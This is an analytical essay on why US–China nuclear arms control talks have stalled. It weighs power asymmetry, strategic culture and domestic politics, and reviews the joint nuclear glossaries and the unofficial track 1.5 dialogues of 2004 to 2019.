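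In Li's account, American analysts look for enemies and measure their capabilities and intentions, while Chinese analysts look for dangerous situations, whether or not an enemy is behind them. When the George W. Bush administration considered a nuclear weapon for destroying deep bunkers, Americans saw a small project that had nothing to do with China, but Chinese experts were alarmed because it might weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons, which protects a country that has promised not to use them first.

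Chinese experts most fear "technical lagging", in which another country masters a military technology that China does not understand. Li traces this fear to the First Opium War, which began in 1839. The fear led China to study the neutron bomb, a weapon that kills mainly by radiation, but China did not deploy it because battlefield use would conflict with its no-first-use policy. The fear also helps explain a Chinese research programme that tracked American missile defence technology from the 1980s.

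Li finds a similar difference between American and Chinese views of deterrence. American theorists distinguish deterrence from compellence, which means using threats to make an opponent act rather than refrain from acting. Suppose a country seizes a neighbour's territory with conventional forces, then threatens to use nuclear weapons if the neighbour tries to take it back. The threat looks like deterrence on its own, but like compellence when considered together with the invasion. Chinese scholars tend to judge the whole sequence, so they often hear a threat when Americans believe they are describing a defensive policy.

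Such habits could spoil talks even when both sides are sincere. An American who explains that missile defences are for use against North Korea is describing intentions, which does not reassure a Chinese expert who fears that missile defence research will produce a breakthrough. Li (2015) complains in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons* that every US–Chinese nuclear dialogue has ignored this fear.

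The cultural explanation accounts well for why China did not deploy the neutron bomb, although cost might also explain it. It is less convincing about strategic stability, because Chinese writings usually define the term much as Western ones do. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2013 that governments generally use the term loosely. Its broadest sense, a world or region at peace and in harmony, is therefore not uniquely Chinese, though Washington has used the narrow sense most consistently.

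Alastair Iain Johnston, who studied Chinese writings on limited deterrence in the 1990s, has also warned about how scholars infer culture from texts. In *Cultural Realism* (1995), he compared ancient Chinese military classics with the Ming dynasty's (1368–1644) policy towards the Mongols. The Strategy Bridge's *Relational Strategic Culture, Strategy-Making, and China* describes the two outlooks he identified. One, drawn from Confucius and Mencius, favoured harmony and avoided confrontation. The other, which he called *parabellum*, treated force as the way to solve security problems. Ming officials followed the second, so anyone who relied on the language about harmony would have misjudged them.

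The Chinese government still uses such language. The State Council Information Office wrote in 2025 that China bases its arms control policy partly on a "cultural tradition of harmony". Stevens (2026), in *Sunzi the Military Classics and the Chinese way of war by punishment*, finds that every leader from Deng to Xi has repeated that China will never bully others or seek hegemony. These statements show how Beijing wants others to see it, but they are poor evidence of how it makes decisions.

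In a 2023 talk, *Caveat Emptor*, Johnston added that some early studies had defined strategic culture so broadly that no evidence could count against it. He advised testing it against other causes and allowing for several cultures within one country. In China he saw elements of a militant Maoist culture, an ordinary power-politics culture and a more liberal one that trusts international institutions. He also warned of "maximum difference imaging", the mistake of assuming that a rival thinks nothing like oneself, and thought Americans and Chinese were especially prone to it.

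Li avoids the worst of these problems by studying experts' reasoning and particular weapons decisions instead of slogans. But Li still writes about a Chinese way of thinking and an American one, and relies heavily on how Chinese experts understand their own tradition.

### Politics

Tong Zhao doubts that the experts' tradition still has much influence. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Zhao (2024) distinguishes "nuclear stability", the narrow American sense of strategic stability, from "political stability". Many Chinese experts value nuclear stability for its own sake, but according to Zhao, China's leaders want political stability, meaning that the United States accepts the Communist Party's rule, coexists peacefully with China and respects its core interests. The leaders see nuclear weapons partly as a way to achieve this, and expect Washington to settle political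 problems before they will discuss nuclear ones.

Chinese experts have not always agreed with that order. Santoro (2022) recalls a 2019 academic exchange at which several of them wanted both countries to insulate nuclear relations from their wider rivalry. If officials now insist on linking the two, a shared Chinese strategic culture can hardly be the whole explanation.

Zhao attributes the experts' loss of influence to changes under Xi. Senior weapons scientists once had direct access to China's leaders, and many favoured restraint and arms control. Under Xi, officials have strong reasons to amplify the leader's views, and stricter secrecy keeps many specialists out of policy discussions. Many of these specialists did not know about the new missile silos until foreign researchers found them. An understanding that experts reach at a workshop may therefore never get to anyone who can act on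 it.

Zhao also uses the build-up to argue that politics now matters more than military need. China did not greatly expand its forces after Reagan announced his missile defence plan in 1983 or after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, but did so later, when American improvements were gradual. Silos cost more than decoys or manoeuvring missiles as a way to beat missile defences. Shortly before the build-up, senior Chinese experts were saying that the existing deterrent was largely credible. When the silos came to light, Chinese state media dismissed them as windmills, although blaming American weapons would have put pressure on Washington.

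Zhao concludes that Xi wanted a "strategic counterbalance", a force impressive enough to make Washington accept China's rise. Earlier leaders had similar ideas. Deng said in 1988 that China would not have been a major power without its atomic and hydrogen bombs and its satellites. But Zhao thinks Xi has gone further, first because he expected American hostility and then because worsening relations seemed to prove him right.

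This is a strong argument against a purely technical account, but each part of it can be read another way. Gradual improvements in American weapons could suddenly matter once they brought China close to losing its ability to retaliate. Zhao accepts that silos can help prevent a disarming strike. Beijing may have denied the build-up out of habit or to buy time. Nobody outside the leadership can check Xi's motives directly, so Zhao infers them from speeches, military articles and private conversations.

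The political condition is also hard for Washington to meet. In 2011 Beijing defined its core interests to include its political system, social stability and economic development as well as its territory. Zhao points out that China has not explained what respecting these interests would require, or how a US president could bind Congress and later presidents to respect them.

### What China learned from arms control

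Wu Riqiang, now at Tsinghua University, offers a version of the asymmetry argument that can explain why Beijing avoids even modest measures. *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025), an article in the journal *International Security*, describes an arms control tradition that China developed as the weaker party. Wu's summary, *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025), separates limits on weapons from risk reduction, which includes hotlines and launch notices. Wu thinks limits are unrealistic for now because China is still so far behind, but its reluctance even to discuss risk reduction needs more explanation.

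Wu attributes the failure to the countries' different experiences of arms control. The superpowers proposed limits on nuclear testing after they had carried out many tests themselves, and China's leaders concluded that stronger states used arms control to hold weaker ones back. They therefore put building forces and keeping them secret ahead of reassuring others. In contrast, Washington and Moscow each feared that the other might strike first out of fear, so hotlines and launch notifications helped both.

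Wu's explanation is partly cultural, because a belief formed when a country is weak can persist after it becomes stronger. Wu thinks China can still change its views through "nuclear learning", drawing on its own experience and that of others, including the Cold War and the war in Ukraine. Unofficial dialogues contribute slowly by training experts and letting officers of China's missile force watch how such discussions work. In an earlier article, *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, Wu urged Beijing to draw lessons from the American–Soviet negotiations.

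Wu says that China needs to give more weight to risk reduction as its forces grow, but does not predict that it will. Wu writes that Chinese strategists are unlikely to see a shared interest in risk reduction until they believe their forces can survive a first strike, and therefore wants Washington to accept mutual vulnerability and hold back its own weapons. Rust reports Wu's argument as a stronger claim, that expansion will force China to adopt a new approach. If China's arsenal grew and its attitude stayed the same, that would count against Rust's version, but Wu could reply that Washington had given Beijing no reason to feel secure.

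### Perception gaps

By September 2026, Zhao was putting more emphasis on misperception. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* describes the nuclear relationship as increasingly the product of "widening perception gaps rather than deliberate strategic design". Mainstream Chinese analysts judge how aggressive a nuclear strategy is by whether it uses nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. They think the United States does both. Americans deny that they aim to win a nuclear war and point to China's unexplained build-up. Each country believes it is only responding to the other.

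Zhao's 2024 report suggests why the perception gap is hard to correct. Most of the Chinese security experts Zhao had spoken to privately seemed to believe that the United States was running illegal biological weapons research in Ukraine, and they took Washington's denial as more evidence of dishonesty. Tight control of information in China sustains these beliefs and may also affect senior leaders. The gap is therefore partly a product of Chinese politics, even if it looks like a cultural difference.

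This explanation gives more reason for hope than one based on a fixed culture or a leader's settled plan. Li argued in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that talks about strategic objectives could reduce competition caused by misperception and overreaction. Zhao is more cautious, sees little prospect of arms control agreements soon, and asks each government to look harder at how its own policies appear to the other.

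All these scholars concentrate on China, but the United States also helped to prevent agreement. According to a Chinese perspective that the Arms Control Association published in July 2026, Washington "never took Chinese concerns seriously". Each explanation also applies to the United States. As the stronger country, it has reason to preserve its advantage, its experts have their own habits of thought, and its presidents have to consider Congress and allies.

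### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are easier to compare by their predictions, so the table applies each one to five kinds of case from the nuclear record.

| Case | Power asymmetry | Strategic culture | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed vocabulary | Experts can agree on terms, because definitions reveal no secrets, but Beijing still refuses figures and limits | Experts struggle over central terms such as deterrence; where they do agree, cooperation becomes easier | Experts can agree, but leaders keep their own meanings and policy does not change |
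| Long dialogue | Talks continue while they reveal little, and produce no limits until China feels secure | Understanding improves slowly, whatever the state of relations | Talks start and stop with the wider relationship, and experts' conclusions rarely reach the top |
| Cooperation with Russia | China keeps its secrets from Russia too, but joins it against American missile defences | Chinese ideas about stability and first use shape joint texts, or cause disputes with Moscow as well | China gives Russia assurances that it refuses to give the United States |
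| A treaty that limits China | China refuses while it is behind, unless the treaty restricts its rivals more or staying out costs too much | China signs if the treaty fits its ideas about disarmament, but resists if it would lag technically | China signs when its leaders want better relations or standing, even if weapons specialists object |
| A larger Chinese arsenal | Growth follows American capabilities, and Beijing becomes more open as its forces become safer | China adds only what retaliation requires, and its old views on secrecy and deterrence persist | Growth follows leaders' fear of American hostility, and talks improve only if relations do |

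Russia, like the United States, has far more warheads than China, but its relations with China are friendlier. If only the size of the other side's arsenal mattered, China would be as guarded with Moscow as with Washington. A supporter of the asymmetry explanation could reasonably reply that Beijing does not expect a Russian attack, but then how much China's weakness matters depends on its political relations with the stronger country.

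The cultural explanation's predictions are least certain for treaties. Li describes both a commitment to eliminating nuclear weapons and a deep fear of falling behind technically. A nuclear test ban would serve the commitment but worsen the fear, so the explanation predicts little unless its supporters say beforehand which matters more. The asymmetry explanation has a similar problem, since a weak state might willingly accept some limits to stop stronger rivals from improving their weapons.

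Wu's account would change the predicted timing, because dialogue might produce only a generation of trained experts for decades, and China's arsenal might grow well before its attitude to risk reduction changed. If perception gaps are the main problem, a larger arsenal could at first make agreement harder by alarming Washington, and dialogue would help only if it changed the views of leaders as well as participants.

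### Why one case can seldom decide

China's refusal to publish its warhead total is consistent with all three explanations. Secrecy protects a small force, which fits the asymmetry explanation. It also fits the cultural explanation, since Li describes a traditional Chinese belief that openness about intentions matters more than openness about weapons. It fits the political explanation because a leader waiting for political concessions would have reason to withhold information.

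Wu has explained China's nuclear secrecy in different ways. In the 2016 Carnegie volume, Wu argued that Chinese holism and traditional culture significantly influenced nuclear transparency. In 2025, Wu put more weight on China's experience as the weaker party. The two accounts are compatible, because a century of foreign invasion and defeat can create a culture that fears weakness. Zhao's political explanation is also partly cultural, since it attributes to Xi a "power politics mindset" rooted in Mao's thinking.

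The causes are harder to separate because they overlap in time. Since Xi took power in 2012, China's arsenal has grown, the leadership has become more centralised and relations with Washington have mostly worsened. Any of these, or several together, could have changed nuclear policy. In the 1990s, Johnston argued in *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization* that the growth of China's forces would depend on doctrine, resources, China's arms control commitments and American decisions.

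Each explanation may also account for a different failure. Beijing could reject a warhead ceiling because its force is small, misunderstand an American offer because its experts reason differently, and suspend a dialogue over arms sales to Taiwan. Evidence that politics ended one round of talks would not show why China had refused limits.

Supporters of each explanation can also dismiss contrary evidence by saying that China is not yet strong enough, that a different Chinese culture prevailed this time, or that relations were not as good as they looked. A useful test requires specifying in advance what would count against each. The asymmetry explanation would be weaker if China accepted a burdensome limit while weak, or remained just as secretive after its forces became secure. The cultural explanation would be weaker if shared definitions made no difference, or if Beijing dropped supposed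 principles whenever they became inconvenient. The political explanation would be weaker if nuclear talks progressed steadily while relations were bad, or if Beijing kept refusing to agree after Washington had met its political demands.

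## Disputed terms and the joint glossaries

Joint glossaries helped resolve ordinary ambiguities between American and Chinese specialists, but they helped less with the most troublesome terms, because the two countries disagreed about the policies behind those terms as well as the words. American and Chinese scientists published one glossary in 2008, the National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, with about 1,000 terms. The governments of the five recognised nuclear states published their own in 2015 and added to it in 2022.

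### Deterrence

The standard Chinese word for "deterrence" is 威慑 (*weishe*). The first character means might, and the second means to frighten. Li writes that *weishe* means coercion, but denies that the translators made a mistake. Li thinks the word reflects a Chinese belief that a country threatening nuclear war is often trying to get its way, even if it calls the threat defensive.

*Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (Santoro, 2022) reports that Chinese experts in unofficial talks were reluctant to use the word "deterrence" because it suggested blackmail and compellence to them. They refused to say that China was modernising its nuclear forces to "strengthen deterrence" of the United States. An American who did not know why could easily have suspected that the modernisation had some other purpose.

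The Chinese word for deterrence cannot have been the whole problem, because Xi and PLA authors use it about China's own forces. Chinese also has a separate word for compellence, 威逼 (*weibi*), whose second character means "to force". The 2008 glossary uses this word and explains in both languages that compellence aims to stop an action already under way, while deterrence aims to prevent a future one.

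This distinction is hard to apply to disputed territory. Suppose Chinese troops landed on an island that Japan controls and China claims, and Washington threatened to use nuclear weapons unless they left. Under the glossary's rule, that threat would be compellence, but a threat made a week earlier to prevent the landing would be deterrence. Beijing would probably see both as attempts to keep China out of its own territory. Li points out that it is often very difficult to tell who changed the status quo first in a small conflict.

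Li objects mainly to keeping a first-use option, which could shield a conventional attack from a counterattack. Li argues that nuclear weapons would have much less coercive effect if countries used them only to answer nuclear attacks. That is why the Chinese government has criticised "nuclear deterrence based on first use of nuclear weapons". A less threatening Chinese word for "deterrence" might have made the talks more comfortable, but the two countries would still have disagreed about first use.

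### Strategic stability

"Strategic stability" translates easily into Chinese as 战略稳定 (*zhanlüe wending*), in which the first two characters mean "strategic" and the last two mean "stable" or "stability". The phrase is ambiguous in both languages because "strategic" can refer either to nuclear weapons or to a country's most important interests. Marco Rubio, for example, used it when talking about avoiding a trade war.

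Many Chinese participants used "strategic stability" in its broad sense and often paired it with "strategic reassurance". Li wrote in 2015 that discussions sometimes ran on two tracks, one about the whole relationship and the other about the structure of nuclear forces, and wanted participants to keep the two from diverging too much.

Santoro gives strategic stability as an example of a term that everyone used but never defined. Over several rounds of talks, the participants did at least learn that they meant different things by it.

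### Active defence

The 2008 glossary records a different problem with "active defence", or 积极防御 (*jiji fangyu*). The Chinese is again a literal equivalent, but the scientists found three established meanings for the term.

In Chinese military strategy, "active defence" means striking only after the enemy has struck, preparing for war to prevent it, and counterattacking vigorously if war comes. In American military usage, it means using limited attacks to deny the enemy a contested area. Missile defence specialists use it to mean intercepting missiles, as opposed to "passive defence" such as building shelters. An American missile defence engineer might therefore misunderstand a Chinese officer who describes China's strategy as active defence, and think the officer means intercepting missiles.

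The scientists solved this problem by printing all three meanings. Neither country had to give up its own usage or change a policy.

### How the scientists compiled the 2008 glossary

A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control had been meeting with each other for almost twenty years, and had often found that they understood a term differently even after an interpreter had translated it. In April 2006 they considered compiling a glossary, and the Chinese group then drafted the first list of terms. The two groups worked mainly by email and met in Beijing in September 2006 and March 2007. They settled the final text in November 2007, after experts in both countries had reviewed it.

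The authors treated terms in three ways:

- They simply paired most terms with an equivalent in the other language, because they saw little risk of misunderstanding.
- If a term had one meaning in one language but several possible counterparts in the other, they wrote a common definition and printed it in both.
- If a term had several meanings even within one language, they often agreed on a single translation but listed the meanings separately.

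They took definitions from international documents where they could, then from government documents, then from respected reference works, and marked any they had altered. If the two sides could not agree on a meaning, they wanted each to understand the other's usage and know that the term was ambiguous. A term's presence in the glossary therefore does not prove that the two sides agreed on its meaning.

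The authors were probably among the people most likely to agree. The head of the Chinese team worked at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, and a senior researcher from the PLA's armaments department led the Chinese review. None of the ten Chinese reviewers listed the foreign ministry as an affiliation. Chinese diplomats are more inclined than technical specialists to treat strategic stability as a matter of the whole US-China relationship, so the glossary may overstate how much the two countries agreed.

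Most of the terms were never in dispute, including "yellow cake" (a uranium concentrate), more than a dozen terms about gas centrifuges, and the titles of treaties. Only about 50 come under the heading of nuclear strategy, among them nuclear blackmail and minimum, limited and maximum deterrence. The index lists mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that each side could destroy the other, but it does not list mutual vulnerability or damage limitation, which are central to the American debate about China.

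The glossary also gives Chinese equivalents for "crisis stability" and "arms race stability", the two parts of the narrow definition of strategic stability, but does not define either, evidently because both seemed clear enough. However, the meaning of "arms race", or 军备竞赛 (*junbei jingsai*, literally "armaments contest"), was not that clear.

According to Li, Americans usually use "arms race" for a competition in which each country builds weapons to protect itself from the other, while Chinese speakers always mean a contest for global dominance. When China promises never to join an arms race, it is therefore ruling out a huge arsenal built for hegemony, but not more missiles to overcome American defences. An American could accuse China of breaking the promise while Chinese officials sincerely believed they had kept it. The Chinese meaning is also convenient for Beijing, which can expand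 its arsenal considerably without admitting to an arms race.

### The glossary of the five nuclear states

The scientists' work led to a similar effort by governments, according to a National Academies project page. In 2011 the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France set up a working group on nuclear terms. China coordinated it, and the five governments delivered the first edition of a joint glossary to the 2015 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

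The P5 Working Group began work on a second edition of its glossary in 2019. Three of its four meetings were in Beijing, and the last was in London in February 2020. The group worked by consensus, so any government could block a definition it disliked. The second edition, *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), added 60 terms in English, Chinese, French and Russian.

The new edition has whole chapters on nuclear materials, energy and inspections, but only three terms under "Strategic Policy":

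- "De-target" means not aiming missiles at any country's territory in peacetime.
- "Nuclear declaratory policy" means policy on nuclear forces that a government announces in public.
- "Positive security assurances" are promises to help a country without nuclear weapons if an aggressor attacks or threatens it with them.

These definitions avoid the main disputes between Washington and Beijing. All five governments had already said in 2000 that their weapons were aimed at no country, so they conceded little by defining "de-target". The definition of declaratory policy covers China's no-first-use pledge but does not address whether other countries should rely on it. The three additions do not include deterrence or strategic stability.

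The five governments also stated that the glossary has no legal status and does not commit any of them, legally or politically, to a negotiating position. This probably made it easier to agree on definitions, but it also left each government free to accept a definition and keep using the word in its own way.

The 2022 edition shows that translators can resolve an ambiguous term when no government has a reason to object. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety from accidents and security against deliberate attack. Li thinks this broad idea helps explain why China kept its nuclear weapons on low alert, since a higher alert might strengthen deterrence but would also make an accidental launch more likely. In 2008, the scientists used *anquan* for "security" in the Chinese title of their glossary. In 2022, the five governments used it for "safety" and used 安保 (*anbao*) for "security".

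Des Browne proposed the five-state process in 2008 as British defence secretary. In a report from the European Leadership Network (2020), he credited the governments with agreeing on common definitions of important terms, and thought that their consultations on nuclear doctrine had helped them manage strategic security. But he was disappointed by their lack of progress on disarmament and had called the group "a cartel".

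### What changed in later meetings

Santoro judges that work on vocabulary considerably improved the unofficial US–China talks. After several years spent largely on basic concepts, the participants could discuss substantive issues and try out ideas. More senior people began to attend, including PLA officers who dealt with China's nuclear weapons. Familiarity may explain some of the improvement, since people who keep meeting usually learn to talk to each other even without a glossary.

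Despite the improvement, the experts still disagreed about what some key terms meant. For a long time they mostly explained their countries' positions and, except in occasional simulation exercises, did little to bring those positions closer. Beijing continued to refuse official nuclear talks. Santoro doubts that anyone can know whether the meetings influenced decision-makers or were merely "talk shops".

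*US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary*, a 2008 news item in Physics Today, described precise definitions as critical to negotiating treaties. The two governments have never negotiated a nuclear treaty with each other, so nobody has tested whether the glossary would help.

### Which explanation the glossaries support

The cultural explanation predicted that the experts would struggle over terms such as deterrence and that agreed meanings would make cooperation easier. The experts did struggle, and their conversations improved, but the governments did not cooperate more as a result. A fair defence of the explanation is that Li called glossaries a useful first step that could not remove differences in belief and reasoning. But China also has a practical reason to call threats of first use coercive, since it has promised not to make them and the United States has not.

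China's weakness can explain why a shared vocabulary did not lead to figures or limits. It does less to explain why the term "strategic stability" remained undefined, because a definition would not have revealed how many missiles China had or where it kept them.

Politics better explains that omission. Adopting the narrow definition would have made it harder for Washington to avoid the question of mutual vulnerability and for Beijing to bring Taiwan into nuclear talks. A vague term let both governments postpone an unwelcome choice. The glossaries therefore support the political explanation only modestly, because this argument relies on what each government stood to lose, not on evidence that either blocked a definition.

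## The unofficial dialogues and the brief official talks, 2004 to 2026

American and Chinese specialists held unofficial talks from 2004 to 2019. They needed four or five years to work out what each side meant by basic terms such as "deterrence", then spent another decade discussing the policies behind those terms. Santoro and Gromoll (2020) explain in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* that Washington sponsored the talks largely to prepare for official ones. The official talks consisted of one meeting between the two defence ministries in 2008 and one between the governments on nuclear arms control in 2023. Both times, American arms for Taiwan prevented a second meeting.

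### How the two series worked

The dialogue consisted of two linked track 1.5 series, one in Beijing and one in Hawaii, which met 11 times each. Roberts (2020), in *Taking Stock*, a collection of assessments by participants from both countries, puts the cost at about $5 million over fifteen years, or less than $230,000 a meeting. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body concerned with weapons of mass destruction, funded the meetings. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary when the talks began, wanted the two militaries to "demystify" themselves to each other.

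The Beijing meetings were larger and gave the Americans access to senior Chinese officers and diplomats. The Hawaii meetings, where both delegations arrived jet-lagged, were less formal. A higher proportion of the participants were academics, and the discussions focused more on concepts and hypothetical crises.

Twenty-nine people attended the first Beijing meeting in April 2004, and later meetings drew more than 80. From 2009 the Chinese team included PLA staff officers, diplomats, weapons scientists and professors, while the American team included retired four-star commanders and serving officials. Officers of China's missile force, then called the Second Artillery, stayed away from the early meetings. In 2009 they began sitting in the back row, where they rarely spoke. Later, retired officers and then serving ones sat at the table and presented papers. Americans had few other chances to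 meet the people who operated China's nuclear missiles.

At first, Chinese participants read out prepared positions. After three to five years, they were willing to say in private which subjects Beijing was reviewing or arguing about, and by the end of the 2000s they sometimes disagreed with one another in front of the Americans. This was useful, but in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (2014), written for a study that Congress had ordered, Wheeler warned that nobody could tell how closely these disagreements matched the debate inside the Chinese government.

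### Mutual vulnerability

At the first meetings, Chinese experts denied that the two countries had a deterrence relationship. According to Roberts, they described China's policy as "counter-deterrence", meaning it took away the value of an enemy's nuclear threats. Yet in almost every session they looked for a sign that Washington accepted China's ability to retaliate.

Senior Americans readily called mutual vulnerability an "objective fact" but said no president could acknowledge it in public. They also explained that some policymakers in Washington worried that a public acknowledgement, even if it reassured China's military experts, might look like appeasement to Communist Party leaders and lead them to act more aggressively in a crisis.

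The phrase "strategic stability" offered a partial compromise. After the Obama administration made it a goal of policy towards China in 2010, Chinese participants came to see it as a tacit admission of vulnerability. *Check Your Expectations* (Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, 2017) reports that by the last Beijing meeting, in August 2017, many of them were comfortable with the narrow American meaning. They had also become more flexible about how Washington might acknowledge vulnerability, and would consider a private statement. But Americans at the same meeting warned that the Trump administration might abandon the term, and it soon did.

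A Chinese speaker in 2017 also said that if Washington withheld recognition, China might conclude that it had to improve and enlarge its forces to be taken seriously. The remark came four years before researchers revealed the new silo fields, and it resembles Tong Zhao's later argument that Xi wanted a force that would impress Washington. It is only one remark, though, and the same speaker insisted that China's main aim was a secure second strike.

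### No first use

In 2008 the Americans learned that US advances in conventional weapons and missile defence had led China's leaders to review whether to keep, drop or attach conditions to their no-first-use pledge. The leaders kept it and decided to protect their nuclear force first by improving the quality of its weapons, because a large increase in numbers would contradict China's promise of a "peaceful rise". China has since built more than 300 silos, so its restraint on numbers no longer seems to hold.

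Chinese participants disagreed, as other Chinese experts have, about whether the pledge would still hold after conventional attacks on China's nuclear forces. Some also asked whether it covered Taiwan. That doubt carries more weight coming from Chinese specialists than from American analysts.

Yao Yunzhu, the retired PLA major general, writes in Roberts's collection that after several rounds the Americans stopped questioning whether China's no-first-use pledge was genuine, though they still doubted it would hold in extreme circumstances. Most of the Chinese, in turn, came to understand that refusing to promise no first use is different from planning to strike first.

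Santoro and Gromoll are more suspicious of China's request for a mutual pledge. They call the reasoning muddled, because China would not need a retaliatory force if it trusted an American promise, and they think Beijing's real aim may be to weaken American alliances. The pledge would certainly weaken them. But China's reasoning is sound enough, since a government can want a promise and still keep weapons in case the other side breaks it.

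### Missile defence

The clearest example of Americans learning something new concerned missile defence. They had expected China to worry about the large interceptors based in Alaska and California. In 2011 Chinese participants gave formal presentations arguing that ship-based SM-3 interceptors could be just as threatening if the ships were near the American coast. American experts considered such a deployment extremely unlikely because the navy did not normally plan to station those ships there. Wheeler reports that most of the Americans had not understood the concern until they heard the presentations.

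The Americans also learned why China was not reassured by their frequent statements that US missile defences were too limited to stop a large Chinese attack. China expected to retaliate with only the few missiles that survived a first strike.

In Beijing in 2010, Hu Side, a senior Chinese weapons scientist, proposed a way to test the two sides' claims, and Linton Brooks, a former American arms control negotiator, expanded on it the next year. Brooks wanted government experts from both countries to spend several days analysing how the American missile defence system would perform against Chinese missiles. In Roberts's collection, Lewis Dunn, the former arms control official, regrets that the two sides gave parallel briefings on missile defence but never followed them with a joint study.

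The argument grew angrier when the United States decided to put THAAD, a regional missile defence system, in South Korea. Its powerful radar might give early warning of Chinese launches. Beijing declined the American government's offer of an official technical briefing, but Chinese participants accepted one in the unofficial talks. They asked how quickly the radar could change direction and how many THAAD batteries it would take to defend South Korea. The answers did not persuade them. One PLA participant said "We are not idiots" in response to the claim that the defences were only for North Korea.

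In 2017 the Americans asked how much defence against North Korea's improving missiles would be too much for Beijing, and the Chinese did not answer. Without a figure, Washington could not have designed a defence that satisfied China even if it had wanted to.

### Crises and the tabletop exercises

Chinese participants disliked talking about how a crisis might escalate and at first vetoed the subject. They thought nuclear war was uncontrollable, so they saw little to discuss. If the United States attacked China's nuclear forces, they said, China would have to retaliate with everything it had left, mainly against cities, or risk losing those weapons too. They may have sincerely believed this, but it was also a useful thing to tell Americans who might be considering a limited strike. Roberts notes that China was meanwhile building a force better suited to limited use.

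The organisers used tabletop exercises, in which teams play governments in an imagined crisis, to get past prepared answers. Setting the crisis between invented countries or between other nuclear states, such as India and Pakistan, allowed more freedom. The teams then discussed attacks on satellites and the danger of basing nuclear and conventional missiles together. They also had what Santoro and Gromoll call a rare discussion of how putting nuclear forces on alert can tempt the other side to strike first.

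The method worked less well when the crisis was near China. In an exercise about North Korea, the team playing China's leaders reached a critical decision and asked what the United States would recommend, so the exercise revealed little about what China would do. Team members later explained in private that Beijing would be in trouble if Pyongyang learned that they had discussed North Korea's collapse with Americans. They also gave a good indication of what China would tolerate, saying that any American intervention there should have limited aims, like the 1991 Gulf War, and should not try to overthrow the government.

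Some of the most alarming misunderstandings came out in ordinary discussion. Chinese participants had reasoned that the American military depends so heavily on satellites that destroying them early would force it to back down. They seemed incredulous when the Americans replied that such an attack would escalate the war and might, in some circumstances, justify a nuclear response. If Chinese commanders thought the same way, an attack meant to end a war quickly could have made it nuclear.

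The two sides had a similar problem over Taiwan. Each expected that the other would have to make the decision to escalate, and each believed its own threats would be more convincing because it cared more about the outcome. Both could not be right, and in a crisis each might have waited for the other to give way.

Understanding each other better did not always make the two sides safer. When the Americans said they worried about China's practice of keeping nuclear and conventional missiles together, the Chinese replied that this made them more confident in the practice, since American fear of hitting a nuclear missile by mistake might discourage an attack.

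### Did Chinese views of arms control change?

The American participants disagree about whether the Chinese position changed. Santoro and Gromoll thought it did. Chinese participants had dismissed American–Soviet arms control as a Cold War relic, but later asked to observe American–Russian negotiations and practice inspections. In 2016 they reported that the PLA was working out how far the United States and Russia would have to cut their forces before China could join negotiations. Several of them suggested that inspections under a narrow agreement might be easier to accept than general openness, which one participant had compared to a guest asking to see the bedroom and look in the closets.

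Roberts, describing the same years, found the Chinese repeating arguments from the 1990s. Both accounts may be accurate, because specialists can become curious about inspections while their government's position stays the same. Beijing has never published the force level that the PLA was supposed to determine.

### Who gained?

Yao considers both series "successful and fruitful". She thinks they built trust, helped the Chinese understand Western strategic terms and improved the advice both governments received. In her view, the best years ran from 2009 until the Trump administration took office in 2017.

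Roberts also calls the process a success that exceeded expectations. But the participants failed to agree on what threatened strategic stability, develop a shared picture of the future relationship or start official talks. He acknowledges that Washington did not change its assurances about missile defence after learning why they failed, and did not offer China a form of arms control that addressed Chinese concerns. China trained many new nuclear specialists during the fifteen years, while the number of Americans working on these subjects hardly grew.

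Li Bin makes a smaller claim, that the talks promoted mutual understanding and helped the two expert communities reach some agreements. Li's best evidence comes from 2020, when the United States, without such talks beforehand, pressed China to join its negotiations with Russia over New START. That treaty's rules for counting weapons did not suit China's force, and American officials could not say what rules would replace them. Li thinks specialists should have discussed the counting rules first. For future talks, Li proposes that Washington promise not to undermine China's ability to retaliate in exchange for Beijing's promise not to seek equal numbers of weapons.

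Santoro and Gromoll conclude that China gained more information from the dialogues, but that what the United States learned was more important. The Americans revealed far more about their policies and programmes, they write, but most of it was already public, whereas Americans could find little of what the Chinese told them anywhere else. Some other Americans think China benefited more, partly because it learned to criticise American policy more effectively.

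Everyone who gave these assessments took part in the talks, and Roberts and Santoro helped to organise them. The agency that paid for the dialogue also paid for Santoro and Gromoll's review. These participants are probably right that the two sides came to understand each other better, since they point to particular misunderstandings that came to light. They have much weaker evidence that this influenced either government. Dunn, another participant, complains that the meetings kept returning to old issues instead of building on earlier agreements, and that nearly two decades of dialogue did too little to stop the slide towards confrontation.

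### Why the series ended

The success of the unofficial talks became an obstacle to official ones. After the Americans had repeatedly asked for official talks, the Chinese began to argue that these were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were working well. The Americans answered that unofficial talks could not replace official ones, and warned that they might stop funding the unofficial talks.

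Chinese participation then declined. The Chinese hosts postponed the 2018 Beijing meeting, citing new American sanctions on the PLA's weapons procurement department and its head. Nobody from the missile force came to Hawaii in 2019. Yao adds that Chinese participants had trouble getting American visas, and that officials harassed several of them at US airports. The Americans gave their Chinese partners until March 2020 to reschedule the Beijing meeting. When they did not, the sponsor formally ended both series.

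Roberts gives several reasons for the decision. The meetings were producing fewer new insights, and the agency wanted to spend its money on talks with allies. American officials also felt they had to carry out their threat, or China would treat the unofficial channel as a permanent substitute for official talks.

The threat did not achieve its purpose, at least not soon, as the official meeting took place more than three years later, in November 2023. In the meantime, Washington lost its regular contact with Chinese missile officers while China greatly expanded its missile force. At an online workshop in September 2020, Chinese experts argued that an unrealistic American hope for official talks had spoiled something useful. They had a point, although the Chinese side had also failed to host a meeting since 2017.

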